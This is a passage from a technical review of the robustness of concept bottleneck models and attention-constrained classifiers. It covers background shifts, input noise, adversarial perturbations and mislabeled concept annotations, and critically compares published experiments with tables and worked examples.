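The label's sensitivity to the pixels is the product of how strongly the concept scores respond to the pixels and how strongly the label responds to the scores. Researchers have argued that this product must be smaller than an ordinary network's gradient because g, the mapping from pixels to concept scores, filters out irrelevant variation.

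That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, because either factor can be large. In the earlier example of leakage, the label predictor put a weight of 100 on "webbed feet" to separate two seabirds with scores of 0.58 and 0.51. A disturbance that lowers the first bird's score to 0.54 changes the predicted species, even though the score still counts as "present". The concept predictor can also fail to filter out the background, in which case the narrow layer passes the error on to the label.

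Rasheed and colleagues add an argument from information theory. They treat it as a sign of reliability if the label is less uncertain given both the image and the concepts than given the image alone. But the model computes its concept scores from the image, so the scores contain no information that the image lacks, and the reduction in uncertainty is zero for every such model.

The experiments also don't test the effect of having a narrow layer. Rasheed and colleagues gave their ordinary network the same layers as the bottleneck model, including the narrow one, and left out only the concept loss. Koh and colleagues also kept the narrow layer in their standard model. Any difference between the models in these two studies therefore comes from training on concept labels.

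### New backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset to test whether concepts protect against a misleading background. They cut the CUB birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of pictures sorted by type of location. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen type of location. They shuffled these assignments for the test images, so that black-billed cuckoos, for example, moved from forest paths to coffee shops. TravelingBirds is a harsher test than Waterbirds, which has only two classes and includes some training images that break the pattern.

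The table compares the errors with those of the same designs trained and tested on the original photographs.

| Model | Label error, original | Label error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

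On the original photographs, the standard model was the most accurate of the four. On TravelingBirds, its error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the bottlenecks'. This is good evidence that concept labels reduced the models' reliance on the background, but the bottlenecks still got almost half of the birds wrong. They also got about eight concepts wrong per photograph, up from fewer than four on the originals. The concept predictors had probably learned something from the backgrounds too, although some of the increase may come from cutting and pasting the birds.

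The joint model also lost its lead over the independent one. The label loss may have added information about the background to the joint model's concept scores, and that information would have become useless or harmful after the shuffle.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The result depends on the background being more closely tied to the label than to the concepts. If every web-footed species in the training set appeared on a coast, sharing the concept across species would offer no protection.

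### Noise that remains after a correction

Corrections should be most useful when an image is degraded, because a radiologist can often read a grainy x-ray that a model misclassifies. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this with salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces randomly chosen values in an image with extreme ones. They corrupted at most 10% of the values, then corrected the models' concepts in random order and recorded the accuracy of the labels.

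Correcting every concept made plain bottlenecks as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. This must happen because a correction replaces a score with a constant, so the label predictor receives the same numbers whether or not the image was noisy.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) did not recover, even with every concept corrected. A correction only selects the "present" or "absent" vector, and the network still computes both from the image. Suppose the "present" vector for "webbed feet" is (2, 1) on a clean photograph and (0, 3) on a noisy copy, and the label predictor gives the two entries weights of 1 and −1. After a birdwatcher correctly confirms the webbed feet in both, the concept adds 1 to the logit for the correct label, "waterbird", on the clean photograph but subtracts 3 from it on the noisy one.

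The extra information in a CEM's vectors makes up for a short concept list. With a quarter of the CUB concepts and clean photographs, a CEM reached 74.4% accuracy and a plain bottleneck 56.5%. But when noise corrupts that extra information, correcting the concepts can't remove the corruption. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. Unlabeled side channels have the same problem, since corrections don't change them.

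Their own design, MixCEM, tries to keep the extra information only when it is trustworthy. Each concept has a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector, which are the same for every image. The model adds an image-dependent vector rᵢ(x) to each, scaled by how certain it is about the concept:

cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) rᵢ(x)

Here c̄ᵢ is the fixed vector, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the image-dependent part vanishes. About half of that part remains at 0.9, and about 92% at 0.99. Shrinking it when the model is uncertain helps because the models were less certain about concepts in noisy images. During training, the researchers also dropped the image-dependent parts at random and added a loss for predicting the correct labels from the fixed vectors alone.

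On clean photographs with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was as accurate as the CEM (74.5%). With 5% of the pixels corrupted and no concepts corrected, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% and the CEM's to 24.1%, drops of about 45 and 50 points from noise that would hardly trouble a person. MixCEM's advantage was much larger once someone corrected the concepts. On noisy animal pictures with a tenth of the concepts, it outperformed the CEM by up to about 48%. The researchers report similar advantages under blurring, lower resolution and geometric distortion, and when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on digits in color photographs.

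They also propose a minimum standard for corrections. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those concepts. A model below this level would be more accurate if it ignored the image and used only the corrected concepts. MixCEM generally met the standard on noisy images, except on CIFAR-10 and, for a few corrections, on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable.

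The scaling only works if the concept predictor becomes less confident when something is wrong with the input. A familiar background in the wrong place, or a perturbation chosen by an attacker, could leave the predictor confident, and the misleading vector would then pass through at nearly full strength. On TravelingBirds, MixCEM did better than the strongest competing designs when the concept list was incomplete. Once all concepts were corrected, it beat an intervention-aware CEM by more than 10 points on the shuffled backgrounds. With the complete list and no corrections, a probabilistic bottleneck did better than MixCEM. That model uses fixed concept vectors, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest keep background information from affecting the predicted label.

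None of this helps when the noise hides a concept from the expert as well.

### Attacking the label or the concepts

An attacker can change the pixels to get a wrong label, change the pixels to get wrong concepts, or change the concept scores directly to get a wrong label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) sorts attacks along these lines, and these differences explain much of the apparent disagreement between two of the main studies.

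Rasheed and colleagues used projected gradient descent to try to change the predicted label, with a limit ε on how far any pixel could change. On the CUB photographs, the ordinary network was more accurate without an attack and at limits up to 0.001. At higher limits, the sequential bottleneck was more accurate. At 0.005, it was 10.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint bottleneck. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. On handwritten digits, the sequential bottleneck was 3.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network at limits above 0.1.

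Their other results don't support their general conclusion that bottlenecks are inherently more robust. The standard defense is adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set. After adversarial training on CUB, the ordinary network outperformed the bottlenecks by about 9%, and it also did better against two kinds of attack that were not part of the training. The concept list also affected robustness, but as concepts were added to the digit task, the bottlenecks' accuracy under attack rose and fell without a clear trend.

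In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023) altered inputs to change the concepts a model predicts without changing its predicted label. In their main example, an attacker imperceptibly changes the pixels of a knee x-ray. The severity grade stays the same, but the score for a bone spur becomes very high, which could lead a doctor to recommend needless surgery. An ordinary check for wrong labels would not catch this.

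An erasure attack is meant to make a present concept look absent. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on randomly chosen test images that the model had classified correctly and whose concepts it had predicted reasonably well. For the knee images, whose concepts are graded, success meant shifting a score by more than 2. Two-stage training spends the first half of training on the concept predictor alone and then trains the whole model at a lower learning rate.

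| Training | Digits | CUB | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Two-stage | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defense | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Two-stage, with defense | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The defense applies adversarial training to the concepts. It repeatedly changes a training image, within a fixed limit, to increase the concept loss, then trains the model to predict the original concepts from the changed image. This made erasure much harder, though almost a quarter of the attempts on bird concepts still succeeded.

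A stronger attack both removes true concepts and adds false ones. On CUB, the joint model kept little of its original explanation under this attack. Of the concepts present before or after the attack, only 20% were present both times. With the defense, this share rose to about 50%.

Sinha and colleagues describe joint training as more vulnerable than sequential training, but which is more vulnerable depends on the attack. On knee images, the combined attack moved the average concept score by 0.57 in the joint model and by 1.06 in the sequential one. Two-stage training with the defense wasn't always best. On bird photographs, an attack that only added false concepts added 23% as many as the two-stage model had originally found, compared with 13% for the defended joint model.

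An attack can change a bottleneck's explanation without changing its label, because many sets of concept scores lead to the same label. The waterbird model from earlier gives "webbed feet" a weight of 2 and "flat bill" a weight of 1, with a bias of −1.5. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the logit is 0.7, and the answer is "waterbird". Suppose an attacker changes the pixels so that the scores become 0.4 and 0.9. The logit falls to 0.2 and the answer is still "waterbird", but the scores now indicate a flat bill and no webbed feet, when before they indicated webbed feet and no flat bill. Rasheed and colleagues would count this attack as a failure because the label is still right, while Sinha and colleagues would count it as a success because the explanation is wrong.

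The two sets of results are compatible because concept training can make labels somewhat harder to attack with small pixel changes while leaving the concepts easy to manipulate. The second finding matters more to a user who relies on the explanation. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* identifies the same weakness, unstable explanations under perturbed inputs, as an obstacle to using concept bottlenecks in medicine.

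### One backbone, two kinds of change

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried more directly to reconcile the earlier studies. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with a post-hoc concept bottleneck built on the same backbone, so that the two models differed mainly in how they reached the label. The test images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture. They modified this generator so that its computation also passes through a layer of named concepts.

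The researchers could change a picture in two ways. A geometric change adds a small amount to the latent code, which alters the picture gradually. A semantic change flips some of the concepts, so the generator might redraw a bird with a different wing color. The researchers then checked whether each model's prediction changed, using only pictures on which the two models initially agreed.

Random changes to CUB-style birds altered the bottleneck's predictions more often than the ordinary classifier's at every strength tested. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when five of the 15 concepts were flipped. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily separated classes, neither model's predictions changed much.

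Random changes don't show what the worst change would do, so Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of the latent code and takes a vote on the resulting labels. If one class wins clearly, no sufficiently small change can overturn the vote. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

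where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13, so no change to the latent code shorter than that can alter the smoothed model's answer. On CUB, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger radii and the higher accuracy after smoothing.

When the researchers instead used an optimizer to search for harmful changes, the bottleneck resisted attacks on the latent code better than the ordinary classifier did, but resisted attacks on the concepts less well. They present this as a stress test, not a strict comparison of the two models. So on CUB, the result for changes to the latent code depended on the test. The same two models did not differ significantly under random changes, the ordinary classifier did better under smoothing, and the bottleneck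 did better under attack.

The choice of classes affected stability more than the bottleneck did. When Zhang and colleagues added new classes to RIVAL-10, both the bottleneck and the ordinary classifier were more stable if those classes looked unlike the old ones. The number of concepts had no consistent effect. Under the largest semantic changes, the bottleneck with 27 concepts changed its predictions slightly less often than the ordinary classifier (9.29% against 9.42%), but the bottleneck with 36 changed them slightly more often (3.11% against 2.65%).

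A changed prediction isn't always a mistake in these tests. Redrawing a bird with five different features may well make it resemble another species. The study shows how robustness can depend on the type of change, but it didn't include pixel attacks, so it doesn't rerun the experiments it sets out to reconcile. A post-hoc bottleneck on a frozen backbone may also behave differently from the bottlenecks in the two earlier studies, which learned their concepts along with the image features.

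### SPECTRA and the size of the concept space

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposes a defense against changes to the concept scores, called SPECTRA. The model scores 312 concepts for photographs of 15 bird species, and a linear label predictor turns the scores into a species. For such a predictor, the distance from an image's concept vector to the boundary with another species t is

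distance = (logit of predicted species − logit of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_y and w_t are the weights of the predicted species and of t. If the predicted species leads by 1 and the two sets of weights differ by a vector of length 2, the distance is 0.5. SPECTRA adds a loss of −log(1 + distance²), multiplied by a strength λₛ, which rewards the model for moving boundaries away from the training examples.

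| Strength λₛ | Accuracy | Reported smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 and accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these results come from different models. The model that reached 4,249.58 lost 10.6 points of accuracy, and the one that lost about 2 points reached 14.30.

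The larger figure also can't be a distance between two concept vectors the model could produce. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so two vectors can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart, when all 312 scores differ by 1. If the nearest boundary were more than 17.7 away from even one image's vector, every vector the model can produce would lie on the same side of it. The model would then predict the same species for every photograph, which is incompatible with its 61.6% accuracy on 15 species.

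Even 14.30 is too large to be a typical distance. If the model assigns two photographs to different species, the straight line between their concept vectors must cross the boundary between those species. The two distances to that boundary can therefore add up to at most 17.7, so they can't both be above about 8.8.

The method of calculation may explain the large numbers. An attacker looks for the shortest change that puts a target species ahead of all others. Sridhar's main algorithm instead finds the shortest change after which the target leads every other species by the same tiny margin. Suppose three species have logits of 5, 4 and −20. To make the second one win, an attacker only has to close a gap of 1. The algorithm would also raise the third species' logit from −20 until it nearly tied with the second, which takes a far larger change and doesn't help the attacker. Sridhar also gives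 a shorter formula that compares only two species, and the reported figures could come from either method.

The defense matters most if it also makes pixel attacks harder, because someone who can write directly to the concept scores could probably overwrite the label as well. Sridhar argues that it does, using the inequality

pixel change ≥ concept change / L

where L is the most that the concept scores can change per unit of change in the pixels. But this only gives a minimum, and SPECTRA has no term that keeps L small. If training made the required concept change 30 times larger and L 60 times larger, the guaranteed minimum would fall by half.

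Sridhar ran pixel attacks but shows only two examples. In one, projected gradient descent changed the area around an albatross's tail, and in the other, random noise covered an albatross's breast. Both attacks changed the undefended model's answer but not the defended model's. Without success rates over many images, these examples don't show that SPECTRA protects against pixel attacks.

### Attention under attack

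Attention mechanisms that concentrate on relevant parts of the input might also be expected to resist noise. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this for differential attention. This mechanism changes the architecture instead of adding a penalty, but it has a similar aim. It computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other to cancel what they have in common:

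output = (A₁ − λA₂) V

In this formula, λ sets the strength of the subtraction and starts at 0.8 by default. Suppose an image has two patches, bird and water. The first map gives them weights of (0.6, 0.4) and the second gives them (0.5, 0.5). With λ at 0.8, the difference is (0.2, 0), so the water no longer contributes.

Suppose a perturbation shifts 0.05 of the first map's weight from bird to water and 0.05 of the second map's weight from water to bird. Both maps become (0.55, 0.45), and the difference is (0.11, 0.09), so the water now has almost as much influence as the bird. If both maps had shifted towards the water, the difference would have been (0.19, 0.01), because the subtraction would have cancelled most of the disturbance.

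Takahashi and colleagues prove the general version. If the two maps are equally sensitive, the difference is 1 + λ times as sensitive as the first map alone when they respond in opposite directions, and 1 − λ times as sensitive when they respond in the same direction. At the default λ of 0.8, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2. The researchers argue that training encourages opposite responses, because the subtraction sharpens the focus only if the maps treat the same region differently. In single-layer models, opposite responses were more common.

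On CIFAR-10, researchers trained single-layer models with different starting values of λ and attacked them by changing pixels by at most one brightness level out of 255. The attack changed 41% of predictions at a starting value of 0.5 and 85% at 0.8, although both models were almost equally accurate on clean images (86.1% and 87.0%). Above 0.8, the success rate fell, reaching 42% at 0.95. This drop does not follow from the formula alone, and the researchers suggest that the subtraction cancels too much at these higher values.

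As layers were added, repeated cancellation reduced the effect of the smallest attacks until the differential model was more robust to them than an ordinary transformer. Larger attacks, of four brightness levels, succeeded most of the time against both kinds of model. Among large pretrained models, a version of CLIP with differential attention was more vulnerable than the original on everyday scenes, but results on ImageNet were mixed.

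These experiments used only adversarial perturbations, so differential attention may still help with ordinary noise or irrelevant context, which is what its designers intended. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with one kind of robustness also has another.

For hybrids, the most direct evidence comes from Robust CCT, a 2026 version of the Concept-Centric Transformer. It adds small perturbations during the first tenth of training so that the concepts respond more smoothly to small changes. The table shows accuracy in percent under projected gradient descent attacks. SAM is a training method for ordinary networks that favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect.

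| Largest pixel change | CUB: original CCT | CUB: Robust CCT | ImageNet: plain transformer | ImageNet: original CCT | ImageNet: Robust CCT | ImageNet: plain transformer with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 91.3 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| 0.003 | 27.5 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 37.0 |
| 0.005 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 20.1 |
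| 0.010 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The added training helped at every attack strength without reducing accuracy on clean images, but the gains were modest, and a pixel change of 0.01 defeated all of the models. On ImageNet, a transformer trained with SAM and without concepts resisted attacks better than Robust CCT, so most of the benefit may come from smoother training, whether or not a model has concepts.

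The developers also tested the models on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Robust CCT classified them by shape more often than the original did. This suggests some resistance to changes in texture, which are closer to natural shifts than adversarial perturbations are. The accuracy figures in the table measure only label predictions, so they don't show whether the concepts or their maps stayed the same under attack.

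### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same network with neither constraint, with a concept bottleneck alone, with attention regularization alone and with both, then tested all four versions under the same corruption. That comparison is needed to find out what a hybrid gains from each part. The ImageNet results for Robust CCT come closest because they include a plain transformer, but they lack a model with only one of the two constraints. The 50 concepts in that experiment were also unnamed patterns that the model learned on its own.

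TravelingBirds would be a suitable test because CUB already has the part locations that an attention target needs. Each model's label errors would show whether the constraints help when the background changes, and its concept errors would show whether the explanation stays accurate. Covering the named body part would show whether the concept scores still depend on it. An attention target on the bird could plausibly help with a changed background if earlier layers have not already mixed the background into the bird's patches. It would help much less against noise or an adversarial perturbation on the bird itself, because the model is supposed to use those pixels.

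## What happens when the human annotations are wrong?

Concept bottlenecks and rationale-based attention losses require many extra labels. An ordinary network trained on the CUB bird dataset needs 5,994 species labels, one per training photograph. A concept bottleneck also needs 112 concept labels for each photograph, or 671,328 in all, and an attention loss needs a mark for every relevant word or image region. People make mistakes even on simpler labeling tasks. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal pictures in ImageNet's validation set.

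A wrong training label changes what the model learns, so it can spoil predictions even on clean x-rays. Grain in an x-ray can spoil the prediction for only that patient, and a radiologist may notice it. If the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, repeating it raises the model's measured accuracy. Training can also make correct labels wrong. Most image models train on randomly cropped photographs, and a crop that cuts off a bird's belly keeps the label "white belly".

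### Flipping the concept labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from annotation errors by flipping each concept label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability, then training bottlenecks on the altered labels. The table shows percent accuracy on CUB. The "all corrected" column gives the independent bottleneck's species accuracy after someone replaces every predicted concept with its true value.

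| Labels flipped | Independent: species | Independent: concepts | Independent: all corrected | Joint: species | Joint: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 96.5 | 99.8 | – | 92.4 |
| 10% | 57.7 | 93.8 | 98.4 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 69.2 | 78.4 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 85.4 | 53.1 | 50.1 | 57.3 |

At 40% noise, the independent bottleneck identified the right species in only 4.0% of photographs, although its concept accuracy was still 85.4%. This is partly because there are so many concepts that, even at that accuracy, the average photograph had about 16 wrong, up from four. That is more than enough to confuse species that differ in only a few. On Animals with Attributes 2, which has only 50 classes, accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 41.9%.

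The concept accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most attributes are absent from any one bird and a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. Park and colleagues call about 23% of the concepts susceptible, meaning that noise lowered their accuracy by more than the average. At 40% noise, the model was right about susceptible concepts 39.6% of the time and about the others 98.6% of the time. This suggests that it was answering "absent" for many features the birds actually had. Those features matter most for telling species apart. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label were all susceptible.

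Random flips make "present" labels especially unreliable for rare concepts. Suppose 5% of the photographs show a red belly. After 40% of the labels flip, 41% of the photographs are labeled "red belly", and only about 7% of those labels are correct. For a concept present in half of the photographs, 60% of the "present" labels would still be correct.

Correcting every concept at 40% noise raised species accuracy only to 53.1%, which is lower than the clean model's accuracy without corrections. Corrections replace wrong concept scores but don't change the label predictor's weights. In an independent bottleneck, the predictor learns those weights from the annotated concepts, so it had also learned from the flipped concept annotations. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" lost nearly all its weight, while irrelevant concepts gained large weights.

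At 40% noise, the joint bottleneck still identified the species correctly in 50.1% of photographs, because the label loss can put species information into the scores even when the concept labels are wrong. But its concept accuracy was 57.3%, far below what it would get by always predicting "absent". Checking only the species predictions would not reveal that the explanations had become nearly worthless.

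Park and colleagues also replaced species labels with random other species, at the same rates. This lowered accuracy only a little, and concept noise alone lowered it almost as much as both kinds of noise together. They suggest that the linear label predictor has too little capacity to memorize wrong species labels. But the result doesn't show that one wrong concept label does more harm than one wrong species label, because the same noise rate produces many more wrong concept labels. At a rate of 40%, about 45 of the 112 concept labels are wrong on every photograph, while 60% of photographs keep the right species label.

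### Sharpness-aware minimization

Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during training to reduce the damage from wrong labels. The same method made an ordinary transformer harder to attack in the Robust CCT experiments. SAM favors parameters that still work well after small changes, so it should discourage memorizing wrong labels, which often requires finely tuned parameters.

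Each training step has two parts. SAM first computes the gradient of the loss L at the current parameters w and moves a fixed distance ρ uphill, to the point where the loss is roughly highest nearby:

ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters, with step size η:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε)

For a single parameter with the value 1 and the loss w², the gradient is 2. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves to 1.1, where the gradient is 2.2. With a step size of 0.1, it then updates the parameter from 1 to 0.78, whereas ordinary training would take it to 0.80. The difference is larger where the loss curves more sharply, which pushes training away from narrow valleys. SAM has to compute a second gradient at every step.

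On CUB, SAM raised species accuracy by 3.9 points at 20% noise (from 50.3% to 54.2%) and by 1.0 point at 40% (from 4.0% to 5.0%). Nearly all of the improvement in concept accuracy came from the susceptible concepts, which gained about four points at both noise levels. But SAM raised species accuracy even more, by 4.7 points, with no added noise, so on this dataset it seems to improve training in general rather than specifically counteract wrong labels. On Animals with Attributes 2, the gains grew with noise, from 1.3 points on clean labels to 3.4 at 20% noise and 4.7 at 40%, which better fits the idea that SAM counteracts wrong labels.

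### Correcting the least certain concepts

After training, a person can still correct some of the model's predicted concepts, and the order matters. The best concepts to correct first would be the susceptible ones, but finding them requires a second model trained on clean labels. Park and colleagues instead computed the entropy of each predicted concept, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and corrected the concepts with the highest entropy first. If a model gives "red belly" a probability of 0.55, "webbed feet" 0.90 and "curved beak" 0.02, the entropies are 0.99, 0.47 and 0.14 bits, so "red belly" is corrected first.

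At 20% noise, correcting ten concepts in random order raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% in a model trained with SAM. At 40% noise, ten corrections in that order brought the SAM-trained model to only 12.4%. Park and colleagues emphasize that a few corrections can nearly restore the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels, but the clean-label model in their comparison received no corrections. With ten corrections, it reached 87.0%.

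Uncertainty is a useful guide here because random flips give the model contradictory examples, which keep its probabilities away from 0 and 1. If annotators keep making the same mistake, the examples are consistent, so the model can be confidently wrong, and the faulty concept ends up at the bottom of the list.

### How real annotators err

Independent flips also average out, which many real mistakes don't. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and with class-level labels all 30 should have the same concepts. If 20% of the labels flip at random, a majority vote within each species leaves fewer than one concept in a thousand wrong. Even at 40%, the vote gets about nine in ten right. A designer could therefore repair much of this noise before training with the same vote that Koh and colleagues used to clean the original annotations, but voting can't remove an error that most annotators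 share.

Errors shared by every image of a species may harm the final label much less than random ones. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the CUB concepts for each species and trained a bottleneck on its answers. By their measure, these annotations had a similarity of 21.8% to the human ones, yet species accuracy fell by only 5.8 points, to 68.5%. Flipping 10% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. A wrong description that applies to every photograph of a species can still identify the species, but a score named "red belly" may then track something else. CUB's class-level labels, which agree with the per-image annotations on about 82% of image-concept pairs, have a milder version of this problem. Species accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether the concept labels are right.

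The researchers also tried less uniform noise. They scrambled labels within groups such as wing colors, flipped neighboring concepts in the list together, and corrupted concepts only where the species label was also wrong. The first two did about as much damage as independent flips. In the third, uncertainty still tended to be higher for the more susceptible concepts. But the errors still fell on random photographs, so none of these tests reproduces a mistaken belief that annotators share.

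In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 crowdworkers to each label all 28 groups of bird attributes in two CUB photographs, giving a probability to every option they thought plausible. About half of the photographs were ones that concept models tended to get wrong. The workers gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. They rarely chose the obscure color "buff", even when it was right, and some were confident about the shape of a wing they couldn't see. Such errors depend on the photograph and on people's vocabulary, and different annotators are likely to repeat them.

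Penaloza and colleagues made artificial noise a little more realistic by using the certainty ratings in CUB. They flipped each label with a probability that ranged from 10% when the annotator was most certain to 40% when least certain. A jointly trained bottleneck lost only two points of species accuracy (from 75.3% to 73.3%), while a concept embedding model lost almost ten. However, the average AUROC of the bottleneck's concepts fell from 0.937 to 0.876. Joint training also protected species accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiments while the concepts deteriorated, so the bottleneck's small loss of accuracy doesn't show that realistic noise is harmless.

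Their remedy, Concept Preference Optimization, changes the concept loss. The model draws a yes-or-no answer for each concept from its predicted probabilities, and the new loss updates the model only where that answer differs from the annotation. If the model gives the annotated answer a probability p, the gradient on the concept's logit has size 1 − p under the usual cross-entropy loss and an average size of (1 − p)² under the new loss. At p = 0.5, the gradient falls from 0.5 to an average of 0.25. With the certainty-based noise, the new loss raised the bottleneck's species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and its concept AUROC from 0.876 to 0.913.

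The researchers prove that wrong labels disturb training less under the new loss, but the proof relies only on every update being smaller, including updates from correct labels. The pull toward the annotation also shrinks least where the model disagrees with it most (from 0.9 to 0.81 at p = 0.1), and wrong labels are often found there. The experiments support the method better than the proof does.

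Annotators can also leave a doubtful label blank. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compared deleting concept labels with corrupting them and found corruption more harmful overall, because wrong labels contradict the correct ones. So asking annotators to guess about a hidden belly may be worse than letting them skip it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead trains a model to estimate separately how ambiguous a concept is to people and how unsure the model itself is. The ambiguity estimates correlated with annotators' disagreement at 0.785 when the model was trained on records of that disagreement, and at 0.523 when it wasn't.

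### Disagreement about rationales

It is often unclear what a correct rationale would be. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well annotators agreed on which words to mark in two hate speech datasets, using Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. α was 0.49 among three annotators of English posts and 0.62 between two experts who annotated Brazilian Portuguese comments. On average, the words that annotators had in common made up 35% of all the words they marked in the English data and 67% in the Portuguese.

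Annotators can agree on a label but disagree on the reasons for it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites a sentiment dataset in which agreement (α) was close to 1 for the labels but 0.3 for the marked words. It also describes three annotators who marked the same two words, "simile" and "metaphor", but chose three different labels because they understood the relationship between the words differently. An attention target can't represent that difference. Agreement was low even among legal experts in *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), where pairs of experts marked the reasons for outcomes in 76 pairings of a human rights case with an article of law.

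Some of this variation comes from people having different reasons in mind. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received a written explanation for each of 201 sentence pairs and marked the words that supported it. Their marks overlapped by 0.889 with each other, but only by 0.659 and 0.712 with the dataset's original marks. People can mark words consistently once they agree on the reason, although the lower figures show that the choice is still partly subjective.

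When annotators mark different words, a designer has to combine their marks into one target. Suppose three people explain why "a dreadful, boring film" is negative. One marks "dreadful", another marks "dreadful" and "boring", and the third marks "boring" and "film". A majority vote keeps "dreadful" and "boring", and the union of all marks adds "film". The intersection is empty, because no word has all three votes. A soft target weights each word by its share of the five votes, which gives (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the four words in order.

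Muscato and colleagues compared several such targets using Eilertsen and colleagues' method, Supervised Rational Attention. Comprehensiveness is again the drop in the model's confidence after the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better.

| Attention target | English accuracy | English comprehensiveness | Portuguese accuracy | Portuguese comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 0.417 | 90.4% | 0.454 |
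| Union | 67.4% | 0.428 | 89.7% | 0.259 |
| Random words | 65.9% | 0.380 | 90.4% | 0.268 |
| Soft target | 68.4% | 0.406 | 90.9% | 0.388 |

On the Portuguese comments, training on random words gave the same accuracy as training on the words the majority marked, but the choice of words did affect the explanations. Comprehensiveness was much higher with the majority's words. On the English posts, accuracy was 3.7 points lower with random words. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the model trained on random words also matched the annotators' marks slightly better than the model trained on the majority's words (0.557 against 0.539). This would be very unlikely if the random words were drawn from the whole post, so they may have been drawn from words that at least one annotator had marked. Each model was also trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

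Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better, but the majority-vote version scored higher on comprehensiveness in both languages. The soft version's clearer benefit is that its predicted probabilities came closer to how annotators split between labels. However, it was also trained on soft labels instead of a single answer per post, so the soft rationales may not be the cause.

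### Missing words and oversized boxes

Leaving important words out of a rationale can hurt a model more than including irrelevant ones. Carton, Kanoria and Tan tested this on a reading comprehension task in *What to Learn, and How* (2021). A trained BERT model answered 68% of the questions correctly from the full text and 74% when it saw only the passages people had marked. The advantage disappeared when the researchers randomly removed about 40% of the marked words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other datasets, the rationales helped only if they kept over 90% of their words.

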